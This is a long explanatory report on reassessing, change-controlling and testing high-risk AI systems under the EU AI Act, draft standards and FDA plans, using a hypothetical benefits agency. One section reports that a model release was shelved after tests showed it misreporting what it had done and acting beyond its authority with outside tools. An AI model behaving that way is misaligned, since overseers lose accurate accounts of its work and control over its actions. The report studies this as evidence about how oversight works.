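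This rule requires a new assessment only if the system itself changes. When the factory closed and the ratio of approval rates fell to 0.78, nobody had changed the software, so the rule would not have required a new assessment.

The condition about planning gives providers much control because they write the initial assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. If the agency covers many possible updates at the start, it has more work before launch and fewer reassessments later. If a system keeps learning, the Act also lets its provider have specific changes assessed in advance.

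Compliance here means meeting the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. "Affected" is harder to define. The most sensible reading is probably that a change affects compliance if it creates real doubt about whether the old assessment still holds. Counting only changes that break a requirement would make reassessment nearly pointless, since the provider shouldn't release such a version at all, while almost every retraining would count if any effect on accuracy or data were enough.

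The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026). This documented purpose can therefore stay the same while staff start using the system for something else.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43. In the Act's 2024 text, providers of benefits systems carry out this assessment themselves. The agency would therefore decide whether its own change was substantial and, if so, assess the changed system. An authority could later ask for the records and disagree.

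### A patch, a retraining and a new use

| Update | Did the agency plan it? | Does it affect compliance? | Does it alter the purpose? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Usually only in general terms | Not if everything else still works | No | Probably not |
| Retraining on the past year's applications | Only if the first assessment describes it | Depends on the test results | No | Depends |
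| Using the scores to detect fraud | No | Probably | Yes | Almost certainly |

A security patch normally helps the system comply, because cybersecurity is one of the requirements. But if the patch replaced a software component and the system stopped recording which officer decided each review, the change would affect compliance with the rules on record-keeping and perhaps on human oversight. The agency should then repair the patch rather than reassess the system without those records.

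Whether a retrained system has to be assessed again depends largely on what the agency wrote in its first assessment years earlier. The update that raised overall accuracy from 90% to 92% but lowered accuracy for group B from 90% to 82.5% would pass if that assessment had set a minimum of 88% overall. If the minimum had applied to each group, the agency would have clear evidence that the update affected compliance.

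Fraud detection is a different purpose. The model was trained to predict who qualifies for a benefit, not who is lying. People with irregular incomes already get lower scores, and they would now attract suspicion as well. Reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits are also high-risk uses under the Act, so the system would stay high-risk. But the agency never assessed it for fraud detection.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked systems as one system when deciding whether they are high-risk, if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Under the same draft, an officer's involvement doesn't remove the high-risk label. The agency therefore couldn't avoid the problem, at least for this classification, by building a separate fraud program that takes the scores as an input and leaves the final decision to an officer.

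### Changes that are hard to classify

CERRE starts with a fairly clear case. A retailer buys software to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs, then also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion. The retailer feeds in attendance data and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. CERRE then describes smaller changes that are much harder to classify:

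- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies, including senior ones.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy.

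A change of settings could easily break the benefits agency's first commitment, even if nobody touches the code or the training data. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants in each group, 500 from A and 475 from B score above the cut-off of 60. Managers then raise the cut-off to 65, which only 400 from A and 300 from B exceed. The ratio of B to A falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The agency could make such cases easier to judge by stating in its first assessment the range of cut-offs it tested.

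Changing one system can also affect another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system hasn't changed. Each system may pass the test on its own while the combination becomes more dangerous. The agency would face the same risk if another ministry used a model to classify jobs as stable or unstable and sent it the results. A contract could require the ministry to give notice before each update.

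It is harder still to tell when a general-purpose assistant needs reassessment. CERRE imagines human-resources staff using one to summarise CVs, then some of them starting to compare candidates with it. Nobody had assessed the assistant for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline to compare the new use against. Officers at the agency could similarly move from summarising an applicant's file to asking the model who deserves the benefit.

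CERRE received support or input for this series of papers from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a high threshold for reassessment. CERRE states that the views are the author's own, and the examples are useful despite the companies' involvement. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 cover the classification of high-risk systems, and they won't be binding even when final.

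### Change control in EN 18286

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the harmonised standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers who follow the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires them to have a quality management system.

The public draft from October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), had a slightly longer list. It was meant to cover Article 17(1), Article 72 on monitoring after release, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation. It did not cover Article 17(2), on adapting the quality system to the provider's size. Neither list includes the articles on data, human oversight or accuracy, for which CEN-CENELEC planned separate standards. The standard could therefore give the agency a presumption that it manages changes properly,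 but not that version 8 is accurate enough.

The draft is free to read but differs from the final standard. CEN's catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), describes the final text as mainly for high-risk systems and drops the word "improvement" from its scope. A later CEN draft cites one of the standard's definitions under a new number. The agency would need to find each of the following rules in the final text before relying on it.

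Under the draft, a provider must control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. The sick-leave column that entered the benefits system unnoticed would be an unintended change. The provider must take any necessary action when a change harms the system's quality, exposes a gap in monitoring, or creates a risk that the provider had not documented and accepted at the previous conformity assessment.

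This comparison with the previous assessment matters when many small updates add up. Suppose ten updates each lower the ratio by 0.02, taking it from 0.95 to 0.75. Comparing the risks of the tenth version with those in the last assessment would reveal the full drop of 0.20. But the Act's definition refers to "a change", so a provider might judge each update on its own and find none of them serious.

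The draft also requires providers to validate modifications that are *not* substantial before putting them into service. Test plans must include numerical limits or other suitable measures for accepting the results. So even if the agency correctly decides that a retraining needs no new conformity assessment, it still has to test the new version.

To know which version they are testing, providers must link each version to its instructions, technical documentation and evidence, and be able to trace it to every organisation that received it. Linking it to its software components, models and datasets is only recommended, but an agency that wants to investigate old decisions has good reason to treat this as a requirement. It can't explain why someone was refused by version 5 if it no longer knows what data that version was trained on.

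Monitoring has to continue from the day a system enters service until nobody uses it. The provider must track whether its safeguards work, partly through feedback from the people affected. It must also define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which can be a single event, a number of events within a period, or a gradual shift. The factory closure could therefore trigger a response under the monitoring rules even though it wasn't a modification.

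The draft's provisions on retirement are mostly about data. The provider must specify how it will destroy or archive data that it no longer uses, without losing records that the law requires. The draft does not require the provider to pass its ethical commitments on to whoever builds the replacement. The closest provision says that the new system's requirements must include, "as appropriate", information from similar earlier designs, and the value register would be an obvious source.

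The draft standard defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, and notes that this is narrower than the concept in ISO 9001, which includes customers' expectations. A voluntary ethical commitment, such as the floor of 0.80, therefore doesn't automatically become a quality objective. The agency could bring the floor into the quality management system by recording it as a control against the risk of discrimination, since design requirements must include the controls that come out of risk management. The procedures for testing, monitoring and changes would then apply to it.

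### Logs that reveal a modification

Some changes become visible only while the system is running. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard on logging, went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN expects to publish it in May 2027. It would require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life cycle, partly to identify situations that could result in a substantial modification. A separate clause covers events that may indicate one.

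An event can be a change in the input data, in the accuracy of predictions or in security. An expected change that doesn't happen also counts. The agency might log these events:

| Event | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| A file arrives with a column that isn't on the approved list | The system's data have changed |
| Accuracy on fully investigated cases falls below its limit | The system may no longer meet the accuracy requirement |
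| The fraud unit starts opening applicants' scores | Staff are using the system for a new purpose |
| Applicants request 600 reviews in a month and officers decide none | Human oversight has stopped |

The entry about the fraud unit is especially useful because no software test would reveal the new use. But a log entry shows only that there may have been a substantial modification. Someone at the agency still has to read the log, ask the fraud unit what it is doing and apply the legal test.

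The draft also defines tracing a system's operation under the Act: a provider or authority should be able to verify from the logs that the system was working in line with the version on the market and within its intended purpose. This would show whether version 8 is running as it should, but not whether it still meets the commitments made for version 1, unless the agency had included those commitments in version 8's requirements.

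### How long must the evidence last?

Article 18 of the Act's 2024 text requires providers to keep technical documentation and related records for ten years after a system enters service. Article 19 requires them to keep automatic logs for at least six months, although the system's purpose may call for longer and other laws may set a different period.

Suppose the agency launches a system in January 2028 and runs it for 25 years. The ten-year duty ends in January 2038, 15 years before the system shuts down. During those 15 years, the agency would still need up-to-date documentation, but it could probably throw away the 2028 records, which are the best evidence of what it originally promised.

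Draft EN 18286 would narrow this gap by requiring providers to keep documents for at least the system's lifetime. But the provider defines that lifetime, so an agency could set it at ten years and keep using the system after that. The presumption of conformity might not last 25 years either, since it holds only while the Official Journal lists the standard.

Six months is too short a retention period for logs in many disputes. If applicants discover in 2031 that refusals in group B rose in 2029, the agency may have deleted the logs that would explain why. For irreversible harm, the logging draft would extend the period until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This might help a family that lost its home after a mistaken refusal.

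Keeping every applicant's log for decades would create a privacy problem. But the agency needs only the number of applications and approvals in each group to check the approval ratio. Recording both numbers for two groups every quarter for 25 years would produce 2 × 2 × 4 × 25 = 400 figures. The agency couldn't use these to explain an individual refusal, but it could identify any quarter in which it broke its promise.

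### Systems that are older than the rules

If a provider put a high-risk system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The Legal 500 adds that this is assessed by type and model, which seems to mean that a vendor could keep selling copies of an old model without the high-risk rules applying to them.

Suppose a bank launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and a competitor launches an identical one in January 2028. The competitor has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, but the bank is exempt until it significantly changes its system's design. If a new model that makes fewer mistakes would save the bank €200,000 a year but compliance would cost €300,000 a year, the bank has a financial reason to keep the worse model.

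A model can drift even when nobody updates it, as in the study of surgery patients by Davis and colleagues, so under the exemption an operator can benefit from keeping a system that is getting worse. The exemption also removes the Act's duty to monitor that drift. There is still a reasonable case for the exemption, since older systems may lack the records that a full assessment needs, and laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to them.

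It's also unclear how much an operator may change before losing the exemption. According to a recital in the Act's 2024 text, a significant change in design is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the test for a substantial modification compares the change with an initial conformity assessment, and an older system usually never had one under the Act. Replacing hand-written rules with a neural network would surely count as a significant change, but retraining the same model on newer data might not, so an old system could go through many versions without being assessed.

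Systems intended for use by public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them, and the 2024 text set the deadline at 2 August 2030. A benefits agency with a fifteen-year-old system therefore has less to gain from leaving it alone than the bank does, and it has good reason to start measuring approvals and recording its commitments before then.

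## Can future updates be approved in advance?

An agency that retrains its model every year would have to ask each time whether the retraining was a substantial modification. It could avoid this by describing the retraining before launch, so that the first assessment covers both the system and its planned updates. Updates covered in this way are called pre-determined changes. The most detailed rules for them come from medicine.

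Medical device manufacturers must generally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already authorised. The FDA published guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a new edition on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the earlier edition, FDA officials stressed that plans are optional. The new edition also covers the changes that still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

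The current edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The 2024 edition has the same structure and explains each part at length, but manufacturers should now use the 2025 wording.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to make updates, whether software or a person will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. Examples are retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age.

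The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks before anyone builds the update. It explains how the manufacturer will keep the test data away from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to the test. A table can link each planned change to its methods, much as the value register links a promise to the design decisions that serve it.

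In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each include only one of the changes. It weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do in combination.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The guidance leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points. The manufacturer can then release a retrained version without a new application only if it clearly gives fewer false alarms and still detects at least 88% of emergencies.

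Suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

### What a plan can't cover

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for) too hard to judge in advance. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan under the August 2025 guidance does not allow unrestricted autonomous learning or model replacement. The benefits agency could therefore use a similar plan to retrain its model each year, but not to start using the model's scores to detect fraud.

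Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too. Otherwise, a manufacturer could lower the pass mark after seeing its update fail.

If an update fails its criteria, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a corrupted data file. If the benefits agency copies this rule, it should record every attempt, because repeated testing gives a bad version more chances to pass by luck.

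If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. A benefits agency that ignored its own plan would face no comparable consequences unless a statute or court made the plan binding.

### Performance across patient groups

The 2024 edition of the guidance recommends that manufacturers consider race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age throughout the plan. Their test data should represent the patients who will use the device, including people in several of these groups. Manufacturers should also work out which high-risk groups need separate evaluation, and how they will detect a change in one group's results after release.

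However, the FDA doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or require each group to do at least as well as before. If the benefits agency followed the guidance, it would have good reason to count approvals in groups A and B, but it would have to set the 0.80 floor itself.

The 2024 edition also refers manufacturers to the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* for a longer list of characteristics, including disability and national origin. A new administration took office between the two editions, so the wording on patient groups is the first thing a manufacturer should check in the 2025 text.

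### Authorised plans in practice

Few devices have a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had one, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers checked what manufacturers had reported about each plan:

| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
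| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All of these | 72% |

So for about 12 of the 43 devices, the manufacturer left at least one element unreported. The FDA may have seen more in the confidential application, but patients can't object to tests they have no way to read about.

Among the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, and 30% used direct correspondence. Labelling seems weak on its own, because staff who have used a device for years have little reason to reread its instructions. They are also the most likely to rely on an outdated sense of when to trust it, as participants did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

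Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. The FDA didn't issue its first final guidance until December 2024, two-thirds of the way through the study period, which may also help explain the low uptake, and some manufacturers may not have planned any major changes. Because the study covers plans rather than updates, it doesn't show whether patients are better off. When discussing its 2023 draft, the FDA acknowledged that evaluating devices with such plans needed further technical analysis.

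One update that did go ahead under a plan was to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the procedure:

1. The FDA authorised the plan together with the original device. It specified the permitted types of change and the method for making them.
2. The developers retrained, tuned and tested the model on separate sets of data, with no patient in more than one set.
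3. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom it correctly clears).
4. For subgroups of patients, the developers compared the new version with the previous one, to confirm that it wasn't worse by more than an accepted margin.

The overall targets stay fixed, but each new version's subgroup results are compared with those of the previous version. This makes no difference at the first update, when the previous version is the original. But if the developers kept the same rule for ten updates, a subgroup could lose a little accuracy each time while the overall results stayed on target.

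### Pre-determined changes in the EU

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment and included in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed these definitions must be, and treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model available.

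The exemption is for systems that keep learning after release. It is debatable whether this includes a model that engineers retrain by hand once a year. But the agency may not need the exemption for such a model, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

A bigger difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas providers of benefits systems carry out their own conformity assessments under the Act. The agency would therefore approve its own plan, and an outside authority might not read it until something had gone wrong.

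Clause 9.3.4 of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 covers pre-determined changes and closely resembles the FDA's guidance. The provider's documentation can include the expected effect on performance, a way to identify each version, a step-by-step procedure with numerical limits, and an impact assessment that covers the cumulative impact of all pre-determined changes. The clause also goes beyond safety and effectiveness, since the provider can test whether the changes increase risks to fundamental rights.

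However, most of the clause uses "can" rather than "shall", so it is mostly optional. Another part of the draft requires the technical documentation to reflect every version, including pre-determined changes. Following the final EN 18286 is voluntary, but an agency that wants the presumption of conformity from it should check whether its clause on pre-determined changes uses "shall". If the clause still uses "can", the agency could follow the standard without assessing the cumulative impact under that clause, although its general duties to test and review changes would remain.

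The draft clause also doesn't specify which earlier version the provider should use as the baseline when it assesses that impact.

### How small losses add up

Imagine that the agency's plan allows each yearly retraining to lower the ratio of approval rates by up to 0.02 from the previous version. The limit looks strict. With 1,000 applicants in each group and 500 approvals in group A, an update may refuse only ten more people in group B. If every update uses the whole allowance, this happens:

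| Version | Approvals in group B | Ratio | Loss since previous version | Loss since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 475 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 465 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Update 5 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Update 6 | 415 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Update 7 | 405 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Update 8 | 395 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

After *n* updates, the ratio is 0.95 − 0.02*n*. The eighth update breaks the agency's promise to stay at or above 0.80, even though every update passed its test. The software now refuses 80 people in group B whom the launch version would have approved, though the agency never decided to refuse 80 more people.

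A fixed baseline prevents this. The agency could add a rule that no version may fall more than 0.10 below the launch ratio, which means a minimum of 0.85. Update 5 would just pass and update 6 would fail. The agency would then have to find a better way to retrain the model or openly propose a different limit.

Testing each version against the floor of 0.80 would also have stopped update 8. But by then the ratio would have been down to 0.81, so even a small rise in unemployment in group B could have broken the promise without another update.

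Comparing each update with the previous version is still useful because it detects sudden losses. If earlier updates had raised the ratio to 0.97 and the next one lowered it to 0.86, the new version would still be within 0.10 of the ratio at launch, but the agency should investigate a fall of 0.11 in one step. The FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version.

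US law also uses a fixed baseline for comparing new devices with older ones. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. A later version can become the baseline only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

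### When the baseline goes out of date

A fixed baseline can eventually block improvements. Suppose the agency has never updated its launch version, and the factory closure has lowered its ratio from 0.95 to 0.78. Engineers offer two replacements. On this year's applicants, one has a ratio of 0.82 and the other 0.77. The result depends on how the agency wrote its rule:

| Rule | Minimum ratio | Replacement at 0.82 | Replacement at 0.77 |
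|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.10 below the ratio measured at launch | 0.85 | Fails | Fails |
| At most 0.10 below the launch version, tested on this year's applicants | 0.68 | Passes | Passes |
| At least 0.80 on this year's applicants | 0.80 | Passes | Fails |

The rule based on the old measurement requires the agency to reject the replacement at 0.82 and keep a version that treats group B worse. The FDA's approach also leaves the existing version in service when an update fails, which makes sense only if the existing version still works well.

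Testing the launch version on current applicants separates the effect of an update from the effect of the economy, and shows that the better replacement improves the ratio by 0.04. But this comparison alone would allow a ratio as low as 0.68, because the launch version itself now does badly. The agency therefore also needs the floor of 0.80.

Old test data can mislead in the other direction. If the agency tested its software only on applications stored at launch, the launch version would still score 0.95, and the tests would miss the effects of the factory closure. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that their tests reflect current patients and medical practice.

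To keep the launch version available for comparison, the agency must maintain software that it may no longer use for decisions and continue to collect every input the software needs. If another ministry stops recording one of those inputs after twelve years, the agency can no longer run a fair comparison and needs a new baseline. It should then publish the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. Without that record, resetting the baseline every few years would bring back the gradual losses that the baseline was meant to prevent.

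There may also be years when no available version reaches 0.80. The agency could reasonably replace a version at 0.78 with one at 0.79, since applicants would be slightly better off. But it shouldn't approve the update under its plan as though the promise still held. It should announce that it is breaking the promise and explain how it intends to get back to 0.80.

### Can a plan protect the right to human review?

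A change control plan can protect human review from some side effects of updates. The agency's review office can keep up with 1,000 refusals a month. The plan could therefore bar any new version expected to refuse more people than that, even if its accuracy and approval ratio are excellent, unless the agency hires more officers first.

The method does not cover a budget cut that closes the review office, because a budget cut isn't a change to the software. The agency would need to monitor the reviews themselves.

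Rules for safety and effectiveness also allow trade-offs that are inappropriate for a right. A hospital may sensibly accept software that misses slightly more emergencies if it gives far fewer false alarms, since staff who hear too many alarms start to ignore them. But if twenty people lose their right to a review, more accurate decisions about everyone else don't restore it. The plan can allow a small margin for the approval ratio, but it should allow none for refusals that nobody can challenge.

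Approval in advance can also weaken people's power to object. A plan written in 2028 might list "more efficient reviews" as a future change. In 2036 the agency could replace review officers with a second model and point out that the plan had allowed this. Few of the applicants affected would have paid attention to the plan in 2028, when they might have objected.

The agency could prevent this by excluding changes to rights from the plan, as the FDA does with changes to intended use. Engineers could then retrain the model or redesign the officers' screen under the plan, but replacing the officers or removing the control that halts refusals would require openly revising the promise. Applying this exclusion to rights extends the FDA's method and is not in its guidance.

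In its 2024 guidance, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether to run old patient data through an updated model and give patients the new results. Applicants could benefit directly if their agency did the same with the past year's 12,000 refusals before each update. If the new version would approve 300 of those people, the agency could write to them and offer a review. Its officers are already working at their limit of 600 reviews a month, so it would have to include the extra 300 in the update's budget.

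## What evidence can show that a new version keeps a commitment?

Running last year's refusals through version 8 of the benefits software shows how that version would have treated people who have already applied. Before releasing it, the agency also needs reason to expect its promises to hold for future applicants. Tests on a sample of cases and mathematical proof can each provide part of the evidence. An assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting, connects this evidence to the agency's promises.

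### How many cases a test needs

A small test can't distinguish a real fall in approvals from an unlucky batch of files. Suppose version 7 approves 50% of applicants in group B and version 8 would approve 45%. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of the size they care about (the power). If each version decides its own random batch of applications, each batch needs

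n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

applications. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and the normal distribution gives the values 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. An agency that refuses 1,000 people a month, about half of those who apply, gets roughly 3,000 applications from each group in a quarter. The two batches would take slightly more than a quarter's applications from group B.

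With only 200 applications in each batch, the test would detect the same fall about 17% of the time. An agency could truthfully report "no significant difference" after such a test, but applicants would learn almost nothing from it.

The agency needs far fewer files if it gives both versions the same ones. Suppose version 8 refuses 6% of all applicants after version 7 approved them, and approves 1% after version 7 refused them. The approval rate still falls by 5 points, but about 220 files are enough to detect the fall with the same significance and power, because the two versions agree on all the other applicants. The agency can also see which applicants lost an approval. If the versions disagree more often, the test needs more files.

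The agency also needs to test whether version 8 will keep the ratio of approval rates above 0.80, which comparing versions doesn't settle. Suppose that in a trial with 1,000 applicants from each group, version 8 approves 500 from A and 420 from B, a ratio of 0.84. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with this result, runs from 0.76 to 0.92, so the true ratio could be below 0.80. The agency should therefore require the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.80. Under that rule, it would block a release if the trial was too small to show that the ratio is above the floor.

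### Promises that allow no exceptions

A single failure breaks some commitments. Suppose the model that writes refusal letters must always mention the right to a review. If it omits this with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct letters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing *n* correct letters, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

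If an agency checks 300 refusal letters and finds no defects, it can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. For an agency that sends 12,000 refusals a year, that could still mean up to 120 defective letters a year. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 letters without a defect, which is two and a half years' worth, and it has to repeat the test for each version. If one letter is defective, the agency needs about 47,000 letters in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

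The trials must also be independent. Failures may depend mostly on details in the file, such as an unusual family situation. If so, having the model write 100 letters about each of 300 old files gives an agency little more evidence than one letter about each. The letters also provide no evidence about kinds of applicants who aren't in the old files. In this case, the agency would do better to have ordinary software insert a fixed sentence about reviews into every letter.

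### False alarms over many updates

An agency that tests every update at the 5% level will eventually reject a harmless one. Over 20 harmless updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With independent tests for three commitments at each update, it rises to 95%. Managers who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore real alarms.

The agency could use a stricter significance level of 0.25% for each test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in 20 tests at about 5%. To keep the same power, it would need about 2,970 applications per batch instead of 1,560. It could instead repeat each failed test on new applications and reject the update only if it fails both times. This would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 0.05² = 0.25% per test, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting a real fall to 0.8² = 64%. The agency should choose its rule before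 seeing any results.

Missing a real fall in the approval rate harms applicants more than a false alarm does. If five updates each lower the approval rate by 5 percentage points, tests with 80% power detect all five falls only about a third of the time. This is another reason to compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

### A release stopped by alignment tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its results in internal tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this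 might be unsafe.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", including the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may be connected to the regressions, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to exceed its authority, but that is speculation. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Jain acknowledged that safety and alignment involve trade-offs and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work.

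Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of the deception and to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, using reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. If the rewarded tasks resemble the old tests, a later version may pass those tests without behaving better elsewhere, so OpenAI will need new tests.

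The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercial release, but weaker evidence that they will do so reliably, because OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such a decision. The benefits agency also judges its own software, so it should at least publish its pass marks before testing version 8.

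### What a proof about a neural network can cover

Neural-network verification is the use of mathematics to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tested. Take an applicant whose file is complete except for *u*, the share of months with irregular income, which is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. A tiny network computes:

h₁ = max(0, 2u − 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − u)

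score = 56 − 10h₁ + 20h₂

Over this range, h₁ stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 0.6 and 0.8, so the score is at least 56 − 10 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.6 = 61. If the cut-off is 60, the software approves this applicant for every value of *u* in the range.

Suppose retraining changes only the weight of 10, which becomes 12. At u = 0.4, the score is 56 − 8.4 + 12 = 59.6, and the new version refuses the applicant. The old proof is still correct, but it applies to a network the agency no longer uses. Since retraining usually changes nearly every weight, engineers have to repeat the verification for each version.

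In larger networks, simple bounds like these become loose. The method assumes every unit can take its worst value at once, even if no real applicant could cause that, so it may fail to prove a rule that the network satisfies. Exact methods avoid this by treating "at zero" and "above zero" as separate cases for each unit. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so these methods must rule out most of them without checking each one.

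In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check the neural networks in an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The system had 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 weights. They proved, for example, that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input for which one network broke a rule it was expected to follow.

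Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they mostly prove a narrower property, that no sufficiently small change to a particular image changes its label. Language models are harder to verify, partly because they have billions of weights. Proving that a model writes neutral summaries would also require first defining neutrality as a mathematical condition on text.

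The agency's scoring model may well be small enough for useful proofs. Engineers might prove that a higher rent, with everything else equal, never lowers an applicant's score. But they can't prove from the weights alone that the ratio will stay above 0.80, because the ratio also depends on who applies.

### Proofs that include the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the world in the proof. Their approach has three components:

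- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of failure. The agency's world model might describe how many people from each group apply and what their incomes are. The verifier might then prove that the ratio has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below 0.80 in any quarter.

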